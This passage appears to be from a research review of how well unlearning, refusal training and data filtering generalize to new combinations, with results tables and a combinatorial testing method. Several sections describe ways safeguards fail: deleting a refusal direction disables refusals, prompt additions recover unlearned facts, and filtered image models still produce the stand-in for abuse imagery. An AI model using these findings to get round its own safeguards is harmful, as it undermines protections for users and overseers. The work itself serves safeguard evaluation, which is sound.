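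MOSAIC also trains on requests that the active rules do not cover. For these, it keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they would be without the tokens, which limits spillover. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with five tokens per category for MOSAIC. Each cell shows the share of forbidden requests refused, followed by the share of permitted requests refused.

| Method | One active rule | Four active rules |
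|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 77% / 10% | 45% / 14% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% / 7% | 99% / 6% |
| MOSAIC | 99.8% / 4% | 100% / 2% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that training on larger sets of rules makes the boundary more precise, which would explain why MOSAIC's spillover falls. The test may also get easier, because four active rules leave only one restricted category whose requests the model should still answer.

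These scores do not measure performance on held-out combinations, because the tokens were trained on the same sets of rules they were tested with. Peng and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they trained each category's tokens alone and then used them together. The model refused only about 50% of forbidden requests with two active rules and 33% with three. That is roughly what we would expect if only one rule took effect at a time, and they report that one category's tokens can dominate the others. A developer could test whether joint training solves this problem for new sets by training on single rules and pairs, then testing on sets of three.

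## Models trained without the concept in their data

A request that gets past erasure, unlearning or refusal training can draw on what the model had already learned about the concept. Data filtering is a different test because the developer removes the concept before training. If a model still produces a car after cars were filtered from its training data, either the filter missed some cars or the model inferred what a car looks like from related material that the developer kept, such as trucks, wheels and roads.

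### Filtering a combination or one of its parts

Suppose a developer objects only to red cars and filters every picture of one out of the training data. The model still learns about cars from blue cars and about red from red buses. It may then combine the two, as Okawa and colleagues' diffusion models did with shapes and colors. Because a model may still produce a combination missing from its training data, the developer has to filter out one of the parts instead.

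Developers face this problem when they try to stop image models from producing child sexual abuse material. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing only such material from the training data is not enough, because a model may combine what it learned separately about children and about adult sexual content. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

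Creţu and colleagues tested how well filtering images of children out of the training data works. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination.

### How much the filter missed

They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best method combined a model that answers questions about images with a search for certain words in the captions. On a labelled sample of about 10,000 images of people, it caught 93.9% of the images with children but also flagged 35% of those without. At that detection rate, a dataset with billions of images would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

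They then used this method to filter two public datasets: LAION-Face, which contains only images with human faces, and CC3M, which is more general. For each dataset, they trained one image model on the full version and another on the filtered version. A slightly better detector was available for LAION-Face, but labelling every image with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

To measure how hard it is to get a forbidden image, Creţu and colleagues count queries, where one query is one request for one image. If each query succeeds with probability *r*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent queries is

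1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The difficulty, *Q*, is the smallest *n* that raises this probability to at least a chosen level, here 95%. For example, if *r* is 20%, 13 queries give a 94.5% chance and 14 give 95.6%, so *Q* is 14.

An image counted as a success if the human rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The ranges below cover two ways of choosing the requests.

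| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child images detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Queries needed after filtering | 9–12 | 7–9 |
| Average apparent age, full dataset | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered dataset | 14.6–15.0 | 13.9–15.4 |

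After filtering, at most 12 queries were enough for a 95% chance of success, only a few more than before. That corresponds to a success rate of at least 22% per query, and a useful filter would have to push it far lower. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could aim to hold off a determined user for a very long time, such as 20 years. If making and checking each image took ten seconds, the success rate per query would have to fall to about one in 21 million.

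The filter made the children in the models' images look about seven years older on average. The query count doesn't reflect this change because it treats everyone under 18 as a child. The average apparent age was around 15, so many of the images were close to that boundary, and raters did not always agree about them. The filter would probably have looked more effective under a narrower definition, such as "under 12".

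The results for glasses may not carry over to abuse material, which is more complex. Still, developers have little reason to rely on a filter alone if it fails on such a simple combination.

### Leftover examples or composition

The two models for each dataset had the same design and starting weights and saw their data in the same order, so the differences between them come from the filtering. But the comparison doesn't explain how the filtered models could still draw children wearing glasses. They may have learned about children from the pictures the filter missed. Some of those children probably wore glasses, in which case the combination was not held out either. Or the models may have pieced children together from images of young adults and other related material.

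Comparing the two datasets doesn't show whether leftover examples were the cause. Children made up about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face images and 0.6% of the filtered CC3M images, and the LAION-Face model needed fewer queries, as we would expect if they were. But LAION-Face was also 15 times larger and contained only pictures with faces, so its model was better at drawing people in general. The older apparent ages also fit both explanations. The detector may have missed more teenagers than young children, or the model may have been extrapolating from adults.

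The text encoder is another possible source of the concept. Creţu and colleagues trained only the network that generates the image and, following standard practice, reused an existing text encoder. That encoder had learned from unfiltered data, so it already had representations of words that refer to children.

Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon, was released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model's training data could not have included it. The model never drew Sprigatito when prompted with its name or any of 20 descriptions. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model easily combined the character with glasses, showing it wearing them in 87 of 100 images.

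This suggests that composition alone may not be enough to recover a perfectly filtered concept, but Sprigatito is an easy case for the filter. Its design is arbitrary, so a model can learn little about it from other pictures, whereas it can learn a lot about what children look like from pictures of adults. A better test would start with a dataset that people had checked by hand to make sure it contained no cars. Researchers could train one model on that dataset and others on copies with 100 or 10,000 pictures of cars added. If the first model could draw a car, it would have to be relying on composition or related material, and comparing it with the other models would show how much leftover examples add.

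Filtering also has limits for models whose weights are public. In the main experiment, further training of the filtered models reversed nearly all of the increase in difficulty, and the Sprigatito result suggests that even a perfect filter would not prevent this.

### Filtering out all people

One early image model avoided the problem of related material because much more was removed from its training data. *GLIDE* (2021) describes a small, 300-million-parameter version trained on several hundred million images after a filter had removed those containing people. Testers who tried to get around the filter never got the model to produce a recognizable human.

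Because its training data contained no people, the model could not work out what a child looks like from images of adults. But this is not a controlled comparison with the child filter. The model was small and might have drawn people badly even without filtering, and the testers could try only a limited number of prompts. When the researchers used a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data to guide image generation, some recognizable facial expressions came back. Filtering one component's training data can therefore fail if another component has learned the concept.

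Removing all people from the training data also makes an image model less useful, since most users want it to be able to draw people. Filtering out only children removes less, but it also affected harmless concepts. Creţu and colleagues requested images of three such concepts that often appear alongside children.

| Request | Effect of filtering out children |
|---|---|
| playground | harder to obtain with LAION-Face, no clear change with CC3M |
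| mother | easier to obtain, but the women looked older with both datasets |
| woman | no harder to obtain, but more often a painting or other stylized image with LAION-Face |

The playground result probably reflects the choice of dataset. In a collection where every picture contains a face, most playground pictures include children, so the filter removes them. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough playground pictures remained after filtering.

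A standard measure of image quality did not reflect most of this damage, changing significantly in only two comparisons. The detector's false alarms caused only part of the damage. When Creţu and colleagues switched to detectors with fewer false alarms, some of the side effects disappeared from the LAION-Face models, but the CC3M model became worse at drawing playgrounds. Even a perfect detector would remove images of mothers and playgrounds that also show a child.

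### Filtering dangerous knowledge from text

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge in language models. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filters targeted text related to a set of biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, between 8% and 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of these documents before removing them.

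Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard version of this test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and the researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. They therefore also used stricter versions. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

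The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them further on related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Circuit breakers, one such safeguard, lost their effect even after training on unrelated Wikipedia text, but the same training made no difference to the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out, while circuit breakers had only suppressed it.

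But the filtered models could still use the knowledge if they were given it. They did well on 1,000 new questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models prevented them from using the passages, but every defense failed when the researchers combined further training with a passage in the prompt.

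Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and found that removing individual tokens was more effective than removing whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth after document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

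One reason is that documents about other subjects can contain short passages about the target. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A filter that removes only French documents would leave those phrases in. Similarly, a filter that removes documents about a dangerous technique could leave in a history book that describes the technique in two sentences.

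Filters that catch more of the unwanted material usually remove more harmless text too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that found 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper instead argues for steering unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterward. The model tends to store related but unlabelled material in the same weights, and one such method still worked when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

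According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. *Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation. Precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and it can learn these tendencies from almost any part of its training data.

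Developers already filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, then doing separate safety training.

### Facts inferred from scattered hints

Even a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave hints about it in other documents. The model might then work out the fact from these hints, as it might with an unlearned fact. But here the hints may be spread over thousands of documents, each revealing little.

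*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One of the five was Paris, but the training examples never said so. They gave only distances to cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, with about 5,000 examples for each place. When asked afterward which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It also assigned the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The model answered without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

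In another task, the model saw individual coin flips and had to learn how often a coin landed heads. Distinguishing a 70% coin from an 80% coin with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine evidence from many examples. The answers of 22 out of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 showed which coin each had seen.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Results were unreliable on more complex problems, and in 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could do this with dangerous knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since then.

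The setup also made the inference easier than it would be after real filtering. The hints were consistent, plentiful and tied to a single name, whereas ordinary training data would bury them in unrelated text. The model already knew Paris well and only had to recognize it, but a developer who filters out a dangerous method hopes the model has never seen it under any name.

Later work suggests that this kind of inference may be less sophisticated than it looks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined several published examples and found that the mechanisms were often simple. In some cases, adding a single trained vector to the model's internal vectors produced the same effect. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences,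 because models link concepts whether or not one implies the other. A model may therefore fill the gap left by a filter with false information, so a tester has to check whether the model's answer is correct as well as whether it gives one.

Models do much worse when they have to combine two newly learned facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined two of them. They did well when they could write out their reasoning. The city experiment may have gone better because only the identity of the place was new, and the model already knew which foods people eat in France.

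Larger models and more training data have helped only a little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about birth years that required going through one other person. Only the largest Transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, reached about 50% accuracy. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the question came with 500 tokens of background text.

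These limits offer little protection in practice, because current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that reasons step by step about the remaining hints is probably more likely to recover a filtered fact than one that has to connect them without writing out the steps. A direct test would be to filter a harmless fact out of a full training corpus, train a strong reasoning model on the rest, and ask it to work out the fact.

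## What changes a removal's reach: training data, training order and internal representation

Most of the experiments on erased, unlearned and refusing models apply different methods to the same model. Others keep the method fixed and vary the model's earlier training, which can show whether that training affects a removal's reach. Researchers have also looked for mechanisms inside models. Some change an internal signal and observe how the model then behaves, which gives causal evidence, while others find only that two measurements are correlated.

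### Facts learned from several wordings

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compared two copies of a model trained on the same invented facts. One copy was trained on a single description of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". The other was trained on three, including "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". The paper made this comparison for three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters using facts about an invented family, and for one of those models using facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset.

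They then unlearned some of the facts in six ways, pairing gradient ascent or task vectors with one of three forget sets:

- the exact sentences from training
- one new description of each fact
- several new descriptions of each fact

Stronger unlearning removes more of the target facts but also more of the other facts. The researchers tried a range of strengths and summarized each trade-off as a score. A score of 0.5 means the model loses target facts and other facts at the same rate, and a score of 1 means it loses only the target facts.

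Copies of the model trained on three descriptions did at least as well as those trained on one in 44 of 48 comparisons when the test used wordings new to the model, and in 39 of 48 when it used the training sentences. The only planned difference between the copies was the training text, so this is causal evidence, although three descriptions also contain more sentences than one.

However, the effect is small. Half of the comparisons use a version of the score that favors models that knew the facts better to begin with. In Llama 2 7B, for example, learning from three descriptions raised the average probability of the right answer in a new wording from 0.47 to 0.68. With the version that corrects for this advantage, the average gain was only about 0.03, from roughly 0.60 to 0.63.

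A plausible explanation is that when only one sentence describes a fact, a model can learn that sentence as a unit and store part of the fact together with the wording, like an interaction term in the additive model. When there are several descriptions, training strengthens what they share, so unlearning any one of them weakens the shared part. This would also fit the finding that type diversity helps small models use phrases in new positions. The explanation is untested because the study did not examine the models' internal vectors.

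Mixing facts together in one text made unlearning less selective. When models learned from short biographies and the researchers tried to remove 100 scattered facts about the family, most scores were close to 0.5. Scores were 0.02 to 0.13 higher when the researchers instead removed everything about 12 people, so that no biography contained both target facts and facts to keep. In a separate test, building each biography from self-contained sentences, one per fact, raised scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

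All these models learned the facts through fine-tuning. If the results also apply to pretraining, a private detail that appeared in a single document might be harder to remove cleanly than its lack of connections to other facts would suggest. A famous fact might be easier to remove in one respect, because the model would have seen it in many wordings, but the model could also infer it from many other facts.

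The length of training may matter too. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly becomes much better on new examples long after it has learned its training data. Models that had grokked forgot the target examples in 5 to 8 steps, compared with 15 to 20 for models that had not yet grokked, and they forgot more selectively. These results don't show whether the forgetting extends to new forms.

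### The same lessons in a different order

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, changed only the order of training. They paired each of 40 harmful requests with a refusal and two differently worded openings of a harmful answer. Llama 3.2 3B learned the three sets of responses one after another, in one of six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the harmful wordings and checked whether the other also became less likely.

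| First | Second | Third | Harmful wordings suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | alternative | target | target only |
| alternative | refusal | target | target only |
| refusal | target | alternative | target only |
| alternative | target | refusal | target only |
| target | alternative | refusal | both |
| target | refusal | alternative | both |

The unlearning step was identical every time, so the difference came from the model's earlier training. Both wordings became unlikely only when the model had learned the target first. Learning the target before the alternative was not enough, as the third row shows. The experiment is small. If order had no effect and two of the six models had suppressed both wordings by chance, the probability that those were the two that had learned the target first would be 1 in 15.

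In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, on general instructions, TOFU, math and refusals. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then trained the models to unlearn them. They measured how far the average log probability fell for the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it, so the score partly reflects whether the unlearning covered new wordings.

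In 13 of the 15 pairings of model and method, the score fell least when the model had learned the refusals last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect.

The recency effect may influence the results of tests based on TOFU, where unlearning usually comes right after the model learns the facts, the order in which unlearning was slowest. A model in ordinary use learned most of its facts long before its final training stages. Results such as the failure of unlearning to carry over from one Hindi script to the other might therefore differ for older knowledge, but only testing could show how.

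Yu and colleagues also prove that history matters in a simple linear model. The main idea is visible with a single weight *w*, which predicts *y* as *wx*. Gradient ascent on the squared error changes the weight at each step to

*w* + 2*ηx*(*wx* − *y*)

where *η* is the step size. Suppose two models learned the same data in different orders and ended up with slightly different weights. Subtracting one update from the other cancels *y*, so each step multiplies the gap between the weights by 1 + 2*ηx*². If that factor is 1.1, the gap is about 117 times larger after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up matching a model that never saw the forget set.

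The theorem covers gradient ascent in linear models, and the experiments extend the finding to NPO and SimNPO in language models. All these tests used only the forget set. Many practical methods, including gradient difference and RMU, also train on a retain set, which might reduce the dependence on training history.

A claim that a method "removes facts in every wording" or "only suppresses one phrasing" may hold only for models with a certain training history. A fair comparison would apply each method to several models that learned the same material in different orders. Developers who start from someone else's model often don't know its training history, so they would have to test the removal on that model.

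Earlier training can also cause an extreme failure to generalize. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a failure in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B and taught Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

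Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the reward had made the model imitate Alice every time, including her refusals. The same pattern appeared in other models, and when the two sets differed in the kind of question rather than the label.

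The setup is artificial and didn't involve removing anything, but it shows how a safeguard could fail on a held-out form for reasons that don't appear in its training examples. If a model had learned to link refusing harmful requests in English with complying with them in Hindi, rewarding the English refusals could make it comply more often in Hindi.

### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's internal vectors largely controlled whether it refused. Deleting that direction made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This evidence is causal because the experiments changed the direction itself.

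If refusal works like a single switch, a model doesn't need separate training to decline each combination, because any request that activates the switch gets a refusal, whatever its topic or wording. Coverage then depends on whether earlier processing activates the switch. On this account, a past-tense request succeeds because it doesn't activate the switch strongly enough.

Later work suggests that refusal is harder to trace to a single direction than it first appeared. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some types involved crime or hate speech, and others involved questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. For each type, they subtracted the average vector for harmless requests from the average for requests the model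 should decline. The resulting directions were related but clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding these directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, with one exception in Qwen. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90% for both kinds of request. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it cited the law or said the question was unclear.

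Deleting them had more varied effects. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused.

| Direction deleted | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one type of refusal (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 types | 87% | 70% | 81% |

A single direction could disable most refusals, but only the direction estimated from varied examples did so in all three models. The same may apply to building a safeguard, since a direction estimated from one category of examples could capture too little of what refusals have in common.

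Joad and colleagues also report that deleting the main safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety topics and left about 30% to 50% of refusals on other topics. This is hard to reconcile with the test used for the table, in which deleting that direction unblocked only 2% of requests in Gemma.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied an earlier step, in which the model represents a request as harmful. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The two prompts in a pair were similar in topic and form, such as plans for growing cannabis and for growing tomatoes. They took the average difference between the model's representations of the harmful and harmless prompts in a category as that category's harm vector, and used a mixture of categories to get a general one.

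Park and colleagues then removed the general part from each category's vector, leaving what they call the category residual. For example, if the general harm direction is (1, 0) and a category's vector is (3, 2), the residual is (0, 2). If only general harm mattered, adding this residual to the vectors for a harmless prompt should not make the model treat the prompt as harmful.

Adding the residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on whether a model judged a harmless prompt to be harmful, while adding several others had almost no effect. All three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order. Like the refusal experiments, this is evidence that adding the signal changes the model's behavior, but a large artificial change may not reflect how the model uses that signal in ordinary requests.

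Judging a request to be harmful did not always lead to a refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the residual for hate raised judgments of harm by 61 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1% of harmless prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5 points and caused refusals on 7%. A model might therefore recognize a new combination as harmful and still answer it, as OpenAI's o1 models sometimes did with past-tense requests.

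If a single general direction controlled all refusals, training a model to refuse one kind of harm should extend about equally to any other kind it recognizes. If category signals also play a part, the training should extend only partly, because a request from an untrained category would share only the general direction. Del Pinal and colleagues' results fit the second account better, since safety training on harassment carried over only partly to chemical and biological topics. Neither Joad and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested held-out combinations, so the link to coverage is still an inference.

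Park and colleagues also found that most residuals strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular at the layer where the researchers added the residual. Later layers could similarly undermine a removal that deletes a concept's direction at one layer, by rebuilding the concept from related signals.

### Attention heads that still hold the answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for the parts of a model that bring back an unlearned fact. They first analyzed knowledge editing, which replaces a fact with a new one, then applied the same analysis to unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn 50 targets, one at a time. For questions the model then declined to answer, they searched for text that made it give the original answer when added to the question. This left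 50 successful cases covering 26 targets.

Xie and colleagues then examined the attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. They used a technique called the logit lens to translate each head's output into probabilities for the next word. Several heads, mostly in later layers, still favored the supposedly forgotten answer.

To test whether these heads mattered, they split each head's output into separate directions and deleted those that contributed most to the answer. The average probability of the answer's first word or word part fell from 54% to 35% when they deleted the top 5% of directions, and to 29% when they deleted the top 10%. The drop is causal evidence that the heads helped restore the fact, but more than half of the original probability remained, so other parts of the model must also have contributed.

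The experiment included only cases where the added text had succeeded, so it cannot show how often unlearning leaves such heads active. It does suggest that unlearning changes the model's default behavior but leaves the old answer recoverable with an unusual prompt, which may be why a removal can seem complete on familiar questions and fail on new ones. A developer could look for active heads even when no tested prompt recovers the fact, but would need to check that their activity predicts later leaks.

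### When a removal spreads too far

Changing one kind of response can also affect topics the developer wanted to leave alone. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* by making models unlearn refusals. They collected a model's own refusals in one domain and used NPO to make them less likely. A developer might want this for a medical or cybersecurity assistant that has to answer questions other models decline.

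The table shows refusal rates after refusals were removed in a domain called "safety". The removal was also tried with a retain set of ordinary requests and refusals from the other domains.

| Domain | Mistral 7B: before | after | with retain set | Qwen2.5 7B: before | after | with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94% | 37% | 41% | 98% | 18% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% | 93% | 13% | 55% |
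| Bias | 97% | 40% | 57% | 100% | 62% | 70% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 97% | 94% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Privacy | 28% | 10% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 25% |

When the developer tried to remove safety refusals, both models lost a larger share of their cybersecurity refusals than of their safety refusals. Mistral lost 85% of its cybersecurity refusals and 61% of its safety refusals. Removing cybersecurity refusals had narrower effects, cutting Mistral's safety refusals from 94% to 64% but barely changing its refusals about bias.

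The retain set repaired some of the damage but rarely all of it. Its refusals came from the same domains as the tests, so the results don't show whether it would protect a domain that the developer forgot to include.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, a term that originally referred to models giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They measured only refusal rates, so their results show that a narrow removal can make a model refuse fewer requests in other areas, but not that the model has become malicious.

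Domains whose internal representations overlapped more in the original Mistral model also lost more refusals. The direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the vectors for safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other domains. The experiment shows that removing refusals in one domain caused losses in others, but it shows only a correlation between overlap and those losses, based on two target domains. A causal test would reduce the overlap between two concepts and check whether the losses spread less.

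### Steering what training generalizes to

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) acts on representations during training. It works as follows:

1. The developer finds directions in the model's internal vectors, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder, which splits vectors into more interpretable features.
2. People or another model inspect the text that activates each direction and pick out those that represent unwanted concepts.
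3. The developer fine-tunes the model with those directions deleted, so the model has to fit the training examples in some other way.

In tests on models trained to write insecure code, CAFT with principal component analysis made misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18 times less common in a Qwen model and 6 times less common in a Mistral model. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Deleting random directions or training on fewer examples worked less well, so simply learning less cannot explain the improvement. This is causal evidence that blocking certain concepts during training changes what a model generalizes to.

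CAFT also worked when every training example contained the same misleading pattern. In some multiple-choice tasks, accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on questions that reversed the pattern. Narrow removal examples pose a similar problem. If a developer trains refusals only on English questions about red cars, the model could learn to refuse because of the English, the color or the car. Deleting the directions for English and red during training might make the model rely on the car, so it would also refuse a Spanish question about a blue car.

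The CAFT experiments did not include removals, so this use is speculative. The developer would also need to know which concepts to block and find directions that represent them cleanly. CAFT failed on one task where researchers could not separate two closely related grammatical concepts. Even a correct deletion can leave traces of a concept that the model learns to use in other ways. If the developer already has examples of the right behavior on new forms, training on them is probably more effective.

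### Comparing architectures

A model's architecture could also affect a removal's reach, but none of these studies compares architectures on new combinations. Two others compare how well unlearning works in general across architectures. One of them, *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), tested image classifiers and found that methods based on further fine-tuning suited ViT, which relates all parts of an image to each other, while methods that raise the loss on the forget set suited Swin, which starts by relating parts within smaller regions.

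*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) applied the same methods to several models that answer questions about images. Gradient ascent left LLaVA-1.5 7B with 98% accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget. In the 13B version, the method lowered that accuracy to 55%, but also lowered accuracy on other people to 66%. Gradient ascent worked much better on Llama 3.2 11B, leaving 58% accuracy on the people to be forgotten and 90% on others.

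These differences may not come from architecture alone, because the models were also trained on different data. To isolate architecture's effect on coverage, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same examples in the same order, apply the same removal until it worked equally well on the trained forms in every model, and then test the held-out forms.

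## How to test a safeguard's coverage of combinations

A short list of subtopics, languages and wordings can produce thousands of combinations, usually too many to test them all. An evaluator therefore needs a way to choose which ones to test, and can proceed in four steps:

1. List the factors that vary between requests, such as topic, descendant, request type, language, wording and format, and the values each can take.
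2. Hold some combinations out of the removal's training examples, but keep every part of them in.
3. Test trained combinations, held-out combinations and harmless near neighbors.
4. Report coverage by distance from the training examples, the worst cell as well as the average, and spillover.

### Listing factors and holding out combinations

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to decline questions about cars. The evaluator might choose these factors:

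| Factor | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Descendant | 20 | taxi, hatchback, police car |
| Language | 10 | English, Hindi, Arabic |
| Request type | 5 | history, repair, cost |
| Wording | 5 | direct question, past tense, description without the name |
| Format | 4 | open question, multiple choice, yes-or-no |

These make 20 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 20,000 combinations. The topic is always cars, and related topics such as buses serve as harmless neighbors.

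Several wordings of each request are worth including in the test. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested models with five forms of each harmful request, all with the same meaning. On average, one form revealed 53% of the unsafe behavior that all five revealed together, and three forms revealed 85%. The five forms were not a random sample of possible wordings, so these figures don't show how many forms would be enough in general.

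For the second step, the developer could leave two languages out of the training examples for each descendant. The model might then be trained to decline questions about taxis in eight languages, with no examples in Hindi or Arabic. If the developer rotates the languages, each is missing for four descendants and present for the other 16, which holds out 40 of the 200 pairs of descendant and language. A failure on taxis in Hindi could not then come from a lack of training on taxis or on Hindi. The held-out pairs are not necessarily hard, since Moisio and colleagues found that measures of a combination's novelty do not reliably predict its difficulty.

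The developer should also leave at least one language out of the examples completely. If the model declines questions about taxis in Hindi but answers them in Swahili, the omitted language, the removal covers new combinations but not new languages.

Outside evaluators can measure coverage, but they often can't tell whether the model generalized to a combination or was trained on it, because they don't know which combinations the developer used. One solution is to apply the same technique to a harmless concept with known training examples, as Vasisht and colleagues did. A developer who responds to a failed test by training on that combination needs new held-out combinations for the next test.

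### Measuring distance and finding the worst cell

Tests of trained combinations should use new questions, so that a model can't pass by memorizing the old ones. The test should also include harmless requests on related topics, in the same languages, wordings and formats as the forbidden requests. Otherwise, the evaluator might not notice that the model now refuses every question phrased in the past tense, for example.

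A simple way to measure distance is to count the changes between a test request and the nearest training example, so "small red car" is two changes from "car". This counts a switch from Portuguese to Spanish the same as a switch from Portuguese to Hindi, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese. The evaluator can also measure how similar the encoded prompts are, as Saha and colleagues did.

The worst cell matters because a user can request it repeatedly. But the lowest score among many cells is partly due to chance. Suppose a removal fails 5% of the time in each of 100 cells, and the evaluator runs 20 tests per cell. There is an 80% chance that at least one cell fails at least 20% of its tests. The evaluator should retest the worst cells with new requests and report the second result.

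### Covering many combinations with few tests

Software engineers face a similar problem when a program fails only with one particular pairing of browser and operating system. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes an application that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to include every pair of components at least once. Such a set of tests is called a covering array, and it saves work because each test covers several pairs at once, ten in this example.

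In the car example, covering every pair takes at least 200 tests, because there are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of descendant and language and each test can include only one of them. In this case, 200 tests are also enough. The evaluator numbers the values of each factor from 0 and runs one test for every descendant *i* and language *j*, with the other values chosen as follows:

- request type: the remainder when *i* + *j* is divided by 5
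- wording: the remainder when *i* + 2*j* is divided by 5
- format: the remainder when *k* + *j* is divided by 4, where *k* is *i*/5 rounded down

For example, the question about descendant 7 in language 3 has request type 0, wording 3 and format 0. Every pair of values from any two factors appears in at least one test.

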